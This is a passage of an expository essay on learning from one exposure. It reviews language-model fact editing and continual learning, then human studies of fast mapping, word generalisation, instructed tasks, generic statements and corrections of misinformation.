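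After learning 542 facts this way, Llama 3.1 8B answered 73.7 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 63.3 percent for methods that put facts in the prompt. The scores were 64.9 and 57.7 percent for Olmo 3, and 79.1 and 53.7 percent for Gemma 3. These results look like the opposite of what Lampinen and colleagues found with plain fine-tuning, but the prompts and the training didn't use the same text. The prompts contained the facts, while Synapse's training articles also described their consequences.

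The gain came mostly from questions about an event's likely effects, such as those on trade or social behaviour. Prompted models declined to answer 44 percent of these questions, while Synapse trains models not to decline without reason. On single-fact questions, the prompted models scored 90.9 percent and beat the Synapse models, mostly because the Synapse models got exact numbers wrong, such as the typhoon's wind speed. Adding ten retrieved facts to the Synapse models' prompts removed that weakness.

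Limiting the changes to relevant answers again required extra data. In a separate test, Zheng and colleagues trained Llama on 100 false facts about real things. After training on those facts alone, its accuracy was 10.0 percent on questions whose answers shouldn't have changed. Adding generated examples of unchanged facts to the training raised this to 52.1 percent, close to the 54.1 percent Llama scored without either kind of training. Accuracy on new questions affected by the false facts stayed at about 77 percent.

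A program could skip the extra text and turn a document directly into weight changes. The fixed matrix that Dherin and colleagues calculated is a very simple case. The method in *Encoding Context into LLM Weights* makes such changes temporarily in language models.

### When someone tells an assistant one sentence

If someone includes the morvet sentence in a prompt to a deployed assistant, then asks what villagers do in October or what to call a bridge that comes down every autumn, a capable model should be able to answer both questions. But the sentence won't affect the assistant's answers to the next user.

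The sentence can return in a later chat if the assistant has stored it in its notes. Web search similarly adds text to the context by finding pages related to the question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. A single new web page about morvets could therefore change the answers many users get within a day, without changing any weights. Its influence would end when the page disappeared or the search stopped finding it.

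This makes a good search important. On ParallelEvents, Zheng and colleagues tested methods that look up facts by following links between them. The models averaged 17.1 percent accuracy and declined to answer 72.5 percent of the time. Often the search had missed the relevant fact, but models also declined when the search had found it. Simpler methods that put facts directly into the prompt did far better.

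Developers have a practical reason not to let every conversation change a model's weights. If a model learned from all its users, some would teach it to be racist, and Transformer points out that even well-meaning users would probably make it forget some of its original training.

### The dispute over lasting learning

Continual learning is researchers' term for a model's ability to keep learning from use without losing what it already knew. In June 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote that its absence was a "huge huge problem" that wouldn't be solved within the next few years. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed on Patel's podcast some months later. They argue that human workers are useful because they improve at a job by doing it, whereas a model begins each task with the same weights and whatever notes it has.

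Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in August 2025 that his company had some evidence that continual learning "is not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Two commentators questioned how much it matters. Nathan Lambert argued that larger systems with more context would eventually appear to learn the way people do, and Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that models could transform the world without continual learning.

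Researchers have made some real progress. Google's Titans design, first published in December 2024, attaches a small memory network to a frozen main model and adjusts the small network's weights whenever something surprising comes up. By September 2026, Zheng and colleagues had reported that a Synapse model's accuracy fell by only 1.2 percent when the number of new facts rose from 542 to 1,536, compared with about 10 percent for the other methods.

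But Synapse inserts all its facts together, after another model has written hundreds of words about each, and its largest run used about 166,000 training pairs. A model that learns from use has to take in one remark after another, mostly without such preparation. Results on that harder task are much weaker. Zhang and colleagues' metatrained model got worse as the number of passages grew, and the models that O'Neill and colleagues taught one fact after another answered fewer than half the questions about earlier facts.

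Whether notes and long contexts can make up for this probably depends on what a model has to learn. They work well for facts, as the reversal experiments show, but may work less well for skills. On the derivatoids, more examples helped in training but hardly helped in the prompt. That was a small test on a model that is now old, but it concerns the kind of learning Patel has in mind.

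## What people keep after one encounter with a new word

People often meet a new word once, in passing, from someone who isn't trying to teach it. Carey and Bartlett (1978), in *Acquiring a Single New Word*, staged such an encounter for 19 three-year-olds and tested them a week or more later. About half of the children had learned something about the word, but hardly any had learned the whole word. Researchers still often cite the paper, the classic source on fast mapping, as evidence that children can learn a word from one exposure.

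### The chromium tray

The children's nursery-school teachers introduced the word during ordinary activities such as setting up for snacks. A teacher took a child aside, pointed out two trays and said, "Bring me the chromium one. Not the red one, the chromium one." The chromium tray was olive green, a colour that children of this age usually call green or brown. According to Thom and Sandhofer (2009), every child fetched the right tray. But Carey and Bartlett point out that a child could do that by avoiding the red tray, without noticing the new word.

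Seven to ten days later, a different adult in a different room showed each child nine colours and asked for the blue one, the chromium one and the yellow one. Eight of the 19 children picked olive for "chromium". The researchers also gave credit to one child who seemed to have confused olive with a similar colour, bringing the total to 47 percent. Among 20 children who had never heard the word, 35 percent passed by the same standard, perhaps because olive looked like the odd one out. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

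Some children showed partial knowledge on other questions. The researchers asked whether "purple", "cold", "chromium" and the made-up word "tearval" were colours. Of the eight children who understood this task, four accepted "chromium" but rejected "tearval". One child now called olive "crum".

Ten weeks after the first round, the teachers used the word twice more. In the next test, 63 percent of the children passed the colour question, but the difference from the untaught group still fell just short of significance (p < 0.08). Only one child had mastered the word. Two others treated "chromium" as another name for green, and a few seemed to know that olive had its own name but said they had forgotten it. Eight children never showed any sign of learning.

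The children probably retained something over the ten weeks, because every child who had accepted "chromium" as a colour in the first test did so again in the second. By then, however, the children had heard the word five times, including twice in the first test. Carey and Bartlett distinguish fast mapping, the child's quick first guess, from a slow "extended mapping" in which the child works out the rest of the meaning over many encounters.

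### Choosing an object and remembering its name

Many later researchers studied only the first guess. *Remembering New Words*, a 2013 review, notes that much of this work tests people immediately after they hear the word. In a typical study, a child needs to remember an unfamiliar name only for a moment. The child sees a few familiar things and one strange gadget, hears the name, and picks the gadget because the other objects already have names.

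Two well-known studies of longer retention seem to disagree. Markson and Bloom (1997) introduced three- and four-year-olds and adults to an unfamiliar object called a "koba" during a measuring game. Even those tested a month later picked out the koba well above chance. In Horst and Samuelson (2008), two-year-olds readily chose the right object when they first heard a new name, but showed no sign of remembering the names five minutes later. *Little evidence for Fast Mapping (FM) in adults* (Cooper, Greve and Henson, 2018) reports that Horst and Samuelson found no retention in any of four experiments unless the experimenter afterwards held up the object and named it again.

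The children's ages explain some of this, since a few months matter a great deal at two. The task matters too, because Horst and Samuelson gave each child several new names, which can interfere with one another, and left the child to work out what each one meant. Children a few months older do somewhat better on a similar task. *Prior Exposure and Toddlers' Sleep-Related Memory for Novel Words* (Axelsson, Swinton and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier studies in which children aged two and a half worked out four new names and, when tested immediately, chose the right object 45 to 60 percent of the time. Guessing would have given 25 percent.

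Working out a name by elimination doesn't seem to make it easier to remember. *Where's the Advantage?* (2021) found that elimination helped children and adults choose an object at first, but after five minutes they remembered these names no better than others, and they forgot them faster. Simple support afterwards helps more. *Mine, Mine, Mine* (2018) found that three-year-olds can remember fast-mapped words for up to a week if someone repeats the name or draws attention to the object.

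Markson and Bloom's study also raised the question of whether fast mapping is specific to words. Their participants remembered which object the experimenter had described as a gift from her uncle about as well as they remembered which one was the koba. Cooper and colleagues cite later evidence that people likewise forget fast-mapped words at much the same rate as other material.

*Fast mapping in hominids* (Labertoniere, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) describes a border collie that fetched an unfamiliar toy when it heard an unfamiliar name, and showed some memory of the pairing weeks later. In another experiment, two dogs that already knew the names of many objects learned new names during play, while 20 family dogs without that experience did not. Learning names quickly may depend on having learned names before.

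### Brain responses to a word read once

Older children and adults pick up many words from reading, where nobody points to an object. In *Semantic integration of novel word meanings after a single exposure in context*, Borovsky, Elman and Kutas (2010) tested whether one sentence is enough to connect a new word with related ones. They recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 24 students and measured the N400, a negative swing in voltage that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears. The N400 is smaller when a word fits easily with what came before, so after "doctor" it is smaller for "nurse" than for "chair".

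Each student read pairs of sentences, some ending in an invented word. In one pair, Peter sat gaping at a centerfold and asked a friend if he could borrow the "yerge". Another pair revealed much less about the word's meaning. A package looked heavy and suspiciously academic, and Bianca was disappointed that her uncle was giving her a "shus". After every 12 pairs, the researchers flashed the recent words on a screen one at a time, each followed by another string of letters, and the student pressed a button to say whether that string was a real word.

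When an invented word had appeared in an informative sentence, the N400 to the second word depended on how close that word was to the meaning the sentence had implied, as with "magazine", "novel" and "accident" after "yerge". When the sentence had been uninformative, the N400 did not differ reliably. Borovsky and colleagues conclude that a single exposure can connect a new word with existing vocabulary if the context is strong enough.

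The first half of that conclusion has better support than the second. In a direct test, the informative sentences did not produce a significantly bigger effect than the uninformative ones. The button presses also gave weaker evidence than the brain responses. After an ordinary word, students responded faster to the same word than to an unrelated one (512 versus 586 milliseconds in the informative condition). After an invented word like "yerge", they averaged 543 milliseconds for the word it stood for and 571 for an unrelated one, but this difference wasn't reliable.

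In a companion experiment, the same researchers used the invented word as the object of a verb. After an informative sentence, the N400 was smaller when the new word suited the verb than when it didn't. But the participants judged a test sentence after each new word. *The Role of Repeated Exposure to Multimodal Input in Incidental Acquisition* points out that they may have realized early on that they were supposed to learn the words, and that an immediate test can't show whether the effect lasts.

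A change in the N400 is good evidence that the reader's brain treated the new word as related to magazines. It doesn't show whether the reader could say what a yerge is, tell one from a newspaper, or recognize the word the next day. Chang and colleagues' probability measurements have the same limitation.

It is also unclear which kind of memory produces the response. A student might have added "yerge" to the network of words she knows (semantic memory), or she might just remember Peter and the centerfold (episodic memory). Korochkina, Nickels and Bürki (2024), in *What can we learn about integration of novel words into semantic memory*, taught 71 adults two sets of names for unfamiliar concepts, one set a day before the test and the other immediately before it. The names taught immediately before the test already produced a different N400 from untrained names, but a small effect on reaction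 times appeared only for names learned the day before. The researchers attribute the brain responses to episodic memory.

Other studies suggest that a new word's effect on other words changes over days. *Tracking lexical consolidation with ERPs* (Bakker, Takashima and colleagues, 2015) proposes that a new meaning immediately affects how people process other words, but does so more automatically after consolidation, the process by which a memory becomes stable and connected to older knowledge. In experiments by Tamminen and Gaskell, newly taught words affected responses to related familiar words most strongly a week later, even when people could no longer recall what the new words meant. Testing whether people can define a word is therefore not a safe substitute for testing whether it influences other words, or the reverse.

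### One mapping and a hundred repetitions

Vasilyeva, Knyazeva and colleagues (2025), in *Neurophysiological evidence of single-shot semantic mapping in the developing brain*, looked for a similar response in 20 Russian-speaking children aged five to seven. Each child was shown four familiar objects and one unfamiliar one, such as a rare tool, and was asked to find the "vapa". The experimenter praised the 18 who chose the unfamiliar object, but the analysis included all 20 children.

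A few minutes later, the children watched a silent film while headphones played the trained word, two familiar words and an invented word they hadn't heard before, about 100 times each. About 200 milliseconds after a word became identifiable, the brain response over the right side of the head was smaller for the trained word than for the untrained one. The researchers interpret this as an early part of the N400 and call it "unequivocal" evidence of a remarkably fast learning mechanism.

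That claim is too strong. The difference between the two invented words was statistically significant (p = 0.038), but the test of whether training had affected invented words differently from familiar ones was not (p = 0.074). The researchers also examined three time windows on each side of the head, which made a chance finding more likely.

Another weakness of the comparison is that the children had heard the trained word before the recording began but had never heard the control word. They might have responded differently because the trained word sounded slightly familiar, whether or not they had attached it to an object. Each word was repeated 100 times, so the repetition doesn't explain the difference, but it does mean that by the end the children were responding to a word they had heard many times. Nobody tested whether the children could still find the vapa afterwards.

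Studies of reading suggest that children learn new words less quickly. Vasilyeva and colleagues describe two experiments in which children aged 8 to 14 needed at least three informative sentences before their N400 to a new word looked like the response to a familiar one.

### Fast storage and slow learning

McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995) offered an explanation of why the brain would store a new experience quickly in the hippocampus but change the neocortex only gradually. In their theory of complementary learning systems, the neocortex uses overlapping patterns of activity for different experiences so that it can pick up what they have in common.

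The overlap makes fast learning dangerous. Suppose a tiny network has one input for "is a bird" and another for "is a penguin", and it predicts whether an animal flies by multiplying each input by a weight and adding the results. After seeing many robins and sparrows, its weights are 1 and 0, so it gives any bird a score of 1, meaning the bird flies. Then it learns about penguins, for which the right score is 0.

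Training on the penguin alone lowers both weights equally, until they are 0.5 and −0.5. The penguin now gets the right score, but a robin gets 0.5 instead of 1, so the network has partly lost what it learned about birds flying. Weights of 1 and −1 would give the right score for both. The network can reach them if training mixes robins with penguins, because each robin pushes the first weight back towards 1. McClelland and colleagues demonstrated this with a larger network, also using a penguin. Training on the penguin alone damaged what the network had learned about other animals, but mixing the penguin with those animals, which they called interleaved learning, did little harm.

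O'Neill and colleagues encountered a form of this problem when they wrote twenty facts into a language model one after another. According to the theory, the hippocampus provides the mixture in the brain. It stores the new information about the penguin at once, then replays it to the cortex many times between other experiences so that the cortex can incorporate it gradually. The theory also helps explain why people with damage to the hippocampus can lose the ability to form new memories but keep many old ones.

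### Naps and replay

Much of this replay may happen during sleep. Axelsson and colleagues describe the current theory, in which a new memory at first depends on weak connections in both the hippocampus and the cortex. During deep, slow-wave sleep, the hippocampus replays the activity and triggers matching activity in the cortex. This strengthens the cortical connections, and eventually the memory no longer depends on the hippocampus.

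In a 2018 experiment, Axelsson and her coworkers taught four fast-mapped words to children aged two and a half. Half of the children then napped and the other half stayed awake. Both groups remembered the words equally well at first, but the children who napped did better four hours later and again the next morning. Their scores stayed level, while the other children's scores had fallen by morning, so a night's sleep many hours after learning didn't undo the loss.

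In the 2021 study, the researchers repeated this with 40 children, except that each time a child chose an object, it moved up the screen and the child heard its name again. The children remembered more of the words, and those who napped did not do significantly better than those who stayed awake. Axelsson and colleagues suggest that sleep matters most when a memory is weak and would otherwise fade.

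That is plausible, but each group had only 20 children. The researchers had calculated that this was enough to detect a difference of about one standard deviation, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Other work on the strength of memories is inconsistent. In one study of adults learning pairs of words, sleep helped people who had practised until they got 60 percent right, but not those who had reached 90 percent. In another, only the better performers benefited from a nap.

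The nap studies are also indirect evidence for replay. Axelsson and colleagues tracked sleep with wristwatches that record movement, which can't detect activity in the hippocampus or show when a child is in slow-wave sleep. Napping might also help simply because a sleeping child doesn't meet new sights and words that could interfere with what they just learned.

### The dispute over a fast route in adults

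In 2011, Sharon, Moscovitch and Gilboa reported that people with severe damage to the hippocampus could learn new words at a normal rate if they learned by fast mapping. If they're right, new facts don't always have to pass through the hippocampus. Cooper and colleagues describe the experiment and what happened when others tried to repeat it.

The participants were four adults with amnesia from hippocampal damage and a group of healthy people. In the fast-mapping condition, they saw a familiar animal, such as a zebra, beside an unfamiliar one and answered a question such as "Is the numbat's tail pointed up?" They had to work out which animal was the numbat, and nobody told them to remember it. In the other condition, they saw one unfamiliar animal or fruit with its name and tried to memorize it. Ten minutes and one week later, they matched each name to one of three pictures.

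After trying to memorize the names, the patients did much worse than the healthy people, as expected, but after fast mapping they did about as well as them. Sharon and colleagues proposed that fast mapping lets the cortex store a new word directly, by connecting it with something the person already knows. Two people with damage to the front of the temporal lobe, an area involved in knowledge of meanings, didn't show the benefit. If the result were reliable, fast mapping could help people with memory loss learn.

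Another group followed the procedure closely with seven patients and found no benefit in either of two experiments. The patients did worse than healthy people in both conditions. Two other studies, one of ten patients with amnesia and one of six people who had had surgery on a temporal lobe, also found no benefit. These two are weaker evidence because the researchers changed the task so that participants only had to click on the numbat, without a question about its features, and because the healthy people didn't show their usual advantage for deliberate memorizing.

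Sharon's group did repeat its finding, with three different patients tested after 24 hours. The benefit disappeared for objects that received a second name five minutes after the first. The group suggests that fast mapping is very sensitive to interference, and that other researchers may have missed the effect by teaching too many words. But interference could also make fast mapping look better than it is. Researchers often run the fast-mapping condition first so that nobody suspects a memory test, and words from it can then interfere when the patients try to memorize the second set. People with amnesia may be especially prone to this interference.

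Cooper and colleagues concluded that the evidence for fast mapping in adults is weak. They then tested the task's components in four experiments with healthy adults, reported in *Investigating Fast Mapping Task Components* (2019). Removing the familiar animal, the need to infer which animal the name belonged to, or both did not make memory worse. In the fourth experiment, 195 participants each completed only one version of the task, and those who deliberately memorized the names did better than those in any fast-mapping version.

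These experiments can't rule out a route that appears only when the hippocampus is damaged, since all the participants were healthy. But they count against the explanation Sharon and colleagues gave for their result. The experiments also tested a less strict kind of fast mapping than the chromium study did, because each unfamiliar item appeared twice during learning.

### When new material fits what a learner knows

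Better evidence for rapid learning in the cortex came from rats. Tse and colleagues (2007) spent weeks training rats to taste one of six flavours of food and then dig for more of it at that flavour's location in an arena. The rats then learned the locations of two new flavours in a single trial. They still remembered the new pairs if the researchers damaged the hippocampus 48 hours after that trial, but not if the damage came after only three hours.

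The hippocampus was therefore necessary at first, but only for a day or two, much less time than the usual account of consolidation suggests. The rats needed a stable map of the arena to attach the new pairs to. Rats that had trained with constantly changing locations didn't learn new pairs in one trial.

McClelland revised the theory in 2013 to take account of this. He returned to the kind of network he had used in 1995 and found that it could already learn new items quickly, without damaging old knowledge, if they were consistent with what it had learned. In the example with two weights, a newly discovered bird that flies already gets the right score from the weight for "is a bird", so nothing about birds has to change. The penguin causes trouble because it contradicts the general rule. McClelland concluded that the cortex learns slowly mainly when new material doesn't fit prior knowledge.

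Children's learning of colour words fits this view fairly well. In the chromium study, children who knew at least nine colour words did no better than those who knew four or fewer. Carey and Bartlett contrast this with Mabel Rice's 1978 dissertation, in which she taught 11 children of about the same age who knew no colour words. They needed an average of 85 trials to learn to say "red" when asked the colour of red objects. After 1,000 trials over several weeks, four of the 11 still couldn't tell red and green apart by name. A child seems to need the general idea that words can name colours before learning from a single remark about a tray, but one or two examples may be enough to supply that idea.

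### A simulation of fast mapping

*Brain-constrained neural modeling explains fast mapping of words to meaning* (Constant, Pulvermüller and Tomasello, 2023) simulated this effect in networks modeled on parts of the brain. Each network had 12 areas, representing regions involved in hearing, speaking, seeing and moving the hands. Each area contained 625 excitatory cells, which make other cells more active, and 625 inhibitory cells, which make them less active. The connections between areas followed known pathways in the human brain.

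The networks learned by a Hebbian rule, which strengthens a connection when the cells at both ends are active together. In this version, each update changed a connection's strength by a fixed amount, Δ = 0.0012:

- If the sending cell was active and the receiving cell was strongly active, the strength rose by Δ.
- If the sending cell was active but the receiving cell was only weakly active, it fell by Δ.
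- If the receiving cell was strongly active but the sending cell was quiet, it also fell by Δ.
- Otherwise, it stayed the same.

This rule changes each connection according to the activity at its two ends, which is closer to what real nerve cells can do. Unlike a gradient step, the rule doesn't require calculating how wrong the network's answer was.

The researchers created 22 networks with different random connections and gave each one six words to learn, three for objects and three for hand actions. In one condition, the networks first trained on the sounds and the meanings separately, much as a baby babbles and handles toys before understanding speech, and then trained on each word paired with its meaning. In the other condition, they trained on the pairs from the start.

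Cells that responded to a particular word and its meaning emerged after 1 to 10 joint presentations in networks with earlier practice, compared with 40 to 100 in networks without it. The practised networks had already formed a group of strongly connected cells for each sound and each object, so the joint presentations only had to link two existing groups. The link depended on hub areas, where pathways from several senses meet. Raising the level of attention in the simulation sped up learning but wasn't essential.

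The count of 1 to 10 leaves out all the earlier practice, so the networks learned from less experience only in the last step. Unlike the participants in the chromium study, the networks received each word with its meaning and never had to infer which object a speaker meant.

The networks also had no hippocampus, so their fast learning shows that a cortex with the right prior knowledge could in principle link a word to a meaning within a few exposures, as Sharon and colleagues had proposed. It doesn't show that human brains do this, and six words are too few to tell whether such quick changes would disrupt a vocabulary of thousands of words.

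## What people can do after one example or one explanation

Remembering a new word is of little use to a learner who doesn't know what else it applies to. The children who fetched the chromium tray had to guess whether "chromium" meant olive green, a kind of plastic or that particular tray, because their one example fit all three.

### Why one example leaves a meaning open

*Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* (Xu and Tenenbaum, 2007) discusses a child who sees a Dalmatian called Max run past and hears an adult use the word "dog". The word could mean Dalmatians, dogs, animals, spotted things or just Max. If the next three "dogs" are other Dalmatians, they rule out only Max. But the child would have good reason to favour "Dalmatians", because four Dalmatians in a row would be a strange coincidence if the word covered all dogs.

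The size principle measures that coincidence. It assumes that the speaker picks examples at random from the things the word covers. If a meaning h covers size(h) things, the probability of seeing n particular examples is

(1 ÷ size(h))ⁿ

as long as h covers all of them, and zero otherwise.

Suppose there are 100 dogs in the neighbourhood and 10 of them are Dalmatians. The probability of picking a particular Dalmatian as an example is 1/10 if the word means "Dalmatian" and 1/100 if it means "dog", so one example favours the narrow meaning by 10 to 1. For three Dalmatians, the probabilities are 1/1,000 and 1/1,000,000, which favours the narrow meaning by 1,000 to 1.

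Learners also have expectations before they see any examples. Suppose that, in the learner's experience, a new word is 30 times as likely to name a familiar kind, such as dogs, as a single breed. After the learner hears the word used for one Dalmatian, "dog" is still three times as likely a meaning as "Dalmatian", so there is a 75 percent chance that the word also applies to a poodle. After three Dalmatians, "Dalmatian" is about 33 times as likely as "dog", and the chance that the word applies to a poodle falls to 3 percent.

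Without such expectations, the learner couldn't generalize. If every possible collection of objects were equally likely to have a name, the learner would always choose the smallest collection, which contains only the examples already seen.

Xu and Tenenbaum tested these predictions on 22 adults, who saw one or three photographs labelled with an invented word and then chose others from a set of 24. In a version for 36 children aged three and four, an experimenter held up ten toys and asked whether each had the same name. The examples were animals, vegetables or vehicles. The table describes only the animals, but its figures are averages over all three categories. They give the percentage of items to which people extended the word.

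| Examples | Adults: dogs of other breeds | Adults: other animals | Children: dogs of other breeds | Children: other animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dog | 76 | 9 | 40 | 17 |
| Three dogs of one breed | 16 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Three different dogs | 91 | 4 | 75 | 8 |
| Three different animals | 91 | 87 | 88 | 62 |

After one example, people were unsure how broadly the word applied, but after three, they mostly settled on the narrowest familiar category that included all three. How often the children heard the word doesn't explain the difference in their responses, because the experimenter named the single toy three times and each of the three toys once.

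The adults were more cautious than the learner in the worked example. Between one and three examples of a single breed, the odds that the word covered other breeds fell by a factor of about 17, or roughly four squared. They behaved as if there were four times as many dogs as Dalmatians, rather than ten. (This is a rough estimate, since it treats the share of choices as a probability.)

The size principle also depends on how the speaker chose the examples. If the speaker breeds Dalmatians, three Dalmatians are weak evidence of what the word means. The experiments tested only which objects a word covers, mostly with familiar categories. Xu and Tenenbaum warn that a few examples may not convey the rest of a concept, such as what makes something an animal or how animals differ from plants.

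### What one sentence can settle

Someone who sees three morvets in June might correctly conclude that the word covers only small wooden footbridges, but no number of June visits would show them that the villagers take the bridges down every autumn. A sentence can supply that fact immediately, because words can refer to things that aren't visible at the time.

A sentence can also pick out one rule from many that fit the same examples. Cole, Laurent and Stocco (2012), in *Rapid instructed task learning*, describe a learner who must infer the rule "lift the red items" by watching. A red dotted hat and a red dotted shirt suggest that the rule is about red dotted clothes. A red striped shoe shows that the dots don't matter, and only a red striped ball shows that the item doesn't have to be clothing. A learner who was told the rule would not need any of these examples.

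They describe learning a task as a search. With four possible signals and four possible actions, a learner may need 16 attempts to find the one correct pairing by trial and error. In their example, rewards for getting closer reduce this to six. The instruction "Point left when you see a hollow diamond" reduces it to one, if the learner knows what "left", "hollow" and "diamond" mean.

### New tasks at the first attempt

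Psychologists rely on this ability whenever they tell participants what to do, but it is hard to study because a task is new only once. Researchers therefore give each person many different tasks and combine the results from the first attempt at each. In one design that Cole and colleagues describe, each task combines three rules from a set of 12. A participant might have to decide whether the answer to "Is it sweet?" is the same for two words and, if so, press a button with the left index finger. *A role for proactive control in rapid instructed task learning* used 60 new tasks and 4 practised ones to study how people prepare for such combinations.

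People can do these tasks correctly the first time, but their behaviour changes sharply between the first and second attempts at a task, even when they do other tasks in between. On the first attempt, they probably rely on holding the instructions actively in mind, while on the second they can also draw on their memory of doing the task.

Cole and colleagues contrast this with macaque monkeys, which take weeks or months to learn to respond when two pictures in a row match. A person can do the same task after hearing one sentence. The comparison exaggerates the difference in learning speed, because the monkey also has to discover what the experimenter wants and the person has had years of practice with language. Macaques can learn a simpler task, linking a picture to an eye movement, in about five trials. Kanzi, a bonobo who understood dozens of English words, correctly followed 74 percent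 of unfamiliar requests such as "Put your ball on the pine needles", about as many as a two-and-a-half-year-old child.

Some patients with damage to the lateral prefrontal cortex, at the front and sides of the brain, seemed to understand and remember instructions but couldn't act on them. In the terms used for networks, they had retention without reach. People can also have trouble with selectivity. A new instruction can trigger the planned action in a situation where it doesn't belong. Cole, Braver and Meiran (2017) call this a "prepared reflex" in *The task novelty paradox*.

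Participants already know how to judge whether grapes are sweet, compare two answers and press a button. The tasks are new only in how they combine these steps, which is all the instructions explain. Cole and colleagues note that some skills, such as a professional tennis player's backhand, are too subtle to convey through instructions.

### One general statement about a kind

"Ravens are black" describes ravens in general without saying how many are black. Linguists call such sentences generics. Cimpian, Brandone and Gelman (2010) found in *Generic statements require little evidence for acceptance but have powerful implications* that generics can teach a lot very quickly.

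In one study, some adults read that an invented animal had a certain feature, as in "Lorches have purple feathers", and estimated what percentage of lorches had it. Their average answer was about 95 percent. Other adults were given percentages from 10 to 90 and judged whether the same general sentence was true. Each person's score was the average of the percentages at which they accepted the sentence, so someone who accepted it at 50, 70 and 90 percent but not at 10 or 30 would score 70. The average score was about 70. With "most" in the sentence, the two averages were the same.

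Cella, Marchak and colleagues (2022), in *Generic Language for Social and Animal Kinds*, repeated the experiment with 112 adults and again found a large difference of about two standard deviations. In another experiment with 213 adults, the difference was equally large for sentences about invented groups of people. This is a little surprising because, without such a sentence, people expected the human groups to vary more than the animals. Brandone, Gelman and Hedglen (2015) found the same kind of difference in children.

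People can therefore learn from one general sentence what would otherwise take many examples. But the sentence can also teach something false, even when the speaker is honest. A speaker who knows that 30 percent of lorches have purple feathers may consider "Lorches have purple feathers" true, while the listener concludes that nearly all of them do. Cella and colleagues suggest that stereotypes can spread this way. Adults in the earlier experiments also accepted a general sentence more readily when the feature was dangerous or distinctive, so people may believe alarming claims on less evidence.

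These studies measure what people conclude right after reading a sentence. They are good evidence of how far people generalize from it, but they don't show how long the conclusions last or whether people would act on them.

### Feeling that one understands

Someone who has heard an explanation may believe they understand it and still be unable to explain it to anyone else. Rozenblit and Keil (2002) named this the illusion of explanatory depth. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, they measured it by teaching participants to use a seven-point scale of understanding and asking them to rate how well they knew the workings of 48 things, such as zippers and can openers. Participants then explained four of them step by step in writing and rated their understanding again.

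People rated their own understanding lower once they had tried to explain. They overrated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or how to cook pasta, which suggests that the drop was not just a loss of confidence after a difficult task. Children also overrate their understanding. Mills and Keil (2004) studied this in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, in two experiments with children from kindergarten, second grade and fourth grade.

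One possible cause is that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to connect a phone to a Bluetooth speaker. They want to know which button to press, not how short-range radio works. A person who can press the right button might well rate their understanding of the speaker highly.

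Rozenblit and Keil asked about things people had picked up over years, so their results don't directly show what happens after one explanation. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* argues that watching an explanation makes learners more likely to overestimate their understanding, because those who can follow what happens assume they also know why. Asking learners whether they understood is therefore a poor test of an explanation, and it is much better to ask them to explain the idea or use it on a new case.

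### Explanations that conflict with what a learner believes

An explanation has to change more when the learner already has a different account. Psychologists call learning "conceptual change" when it requires people to revise the ideas they reason with, rather than add a fact to them.

The best-known example is the shape of the earth. Most young children have heard that it is round, but the ground looks flat, and unsupported things fall. In *Mental Models of the Earth*, Vosniadou and Brewer (1992) interviewed 60 American children from the first, third and fifth grades. They asked questions that went beyond the sentence the children had been taught, such as whether someone who kept walking would reach the edge.

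Only 23 of the children consistently described a sphere with people living all over it. Twelve described a hollow ball with people living on flat ground inside, and eight believed in two earths, a round one in the sky and a flat one to live on. Four described a sphere flattened at the top and bottom, two described a flat disc or rectangle, and the other 11 gave mixed answers. The number describing a proper sphere rose from 3 of 20 in the first grade to 12 of 20 in the fifth. Many of the others had reconciled the idea that the earth is round with their belief that people need flat ground to stand on.

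Nobes and Panagiotaki (2007) challenged this interpretation by giving adults a similar drawing task and questions. Fewer than half of the drawings were scientifically correct, often because the adults found the instructions confusing. Children may have given some of their odd answers for the same reason, so the hollow earth could be partly an idea they made up to answer a puzzling question, rather than a theory they already held. Either way, a child who could repeat "The earth is round" couldn't necessarily use the idea to answer other questions.

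Earlier beliefs can interfere with people's judgments even after they have learned the correct theory. In *Scientific Knowledge Suppresses but Does Not Supplant Earlier Intuitions*, Shtulman and Valcarcel (2012) had 150 college students judge 200 statements as true or false as quickly as they could. The scientific and intuitive views agreed on some statements, such as "The moon revolves around the Earth", and disagreed on others that used the same relation, such as "The Earth revolves around the sun". In all ten subjects tested, including evolution, fractions and heat, students were slower and less accurate on the statements where the two views disagreed.

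The short delay suggests that learning the new theory hadn't erased the students' old intuition, and that they had to overcome it each time. It doesn't mean they secretly believed the sun goes round the earth. They usually gave the scientific answer, and a short delay is a much milder failure than a wrong prediction.

### Claims that survive a correction

People can keep relying on a belief they formed only minutes earlier, even after it is corrected. Johnson and Seifert (1994), in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*, gave people a series of short reports about a warehouse fire. One report said that a closet had contained oil paint and gas cylinders, and a later one said that the closet had been empty. When asked questions such as why there was so much smoke, many people still mentioned the paint or gas, even though they remembered the correction. This effect persisted even when the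 correction came immediately after the false report.

People keep relying on the retracted claim partly because, without the paint and gas, they no longer know what caused the smoke, and a poor explanation may seem better than none. Johnson and Seifert found that people relied on the claim much less when the correction came with another cause, such as evidence of arson. Merely mentioning paint and gas elsewhere, without using them to explain the fire, didn't have the same influence.

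False claims seem to have only a small influence, on average, after they are corrected. Walter and Tukachinsky (2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation*. Corrections removed most of the claims' influence, and the remaining correlation of about 0.05 was barely statistically significant. Corrections worked less well when people had heard the claim repeatedly, when it came from a credible source, or when the correction came after a delay.

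Edited language models likewise often repeat a new fact but answer related questions as if the old one were still true. In people, the warehouse experiment suggests that giving them a whole new explanation helps more than replacing only the incorrect sentence.

### What the learner has to add

In *Self-Explanations* (1989), the psychologist Michelene Chi and her colleagues studied how students who learn a lot from an explanation differ from those who learn little. They recorded college students thinking aloud as they studied worked examples in mechanics, then compared the four who did best on later problems with the four who did worst. The better group solved 82 percent of the problems and the weaker group 46 percent. While studying, the better students worked out why a step was allowed or what it implied when the book only stated the step. They made about 15 explanatory remarks per example,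 compared with about three for the weaker students.

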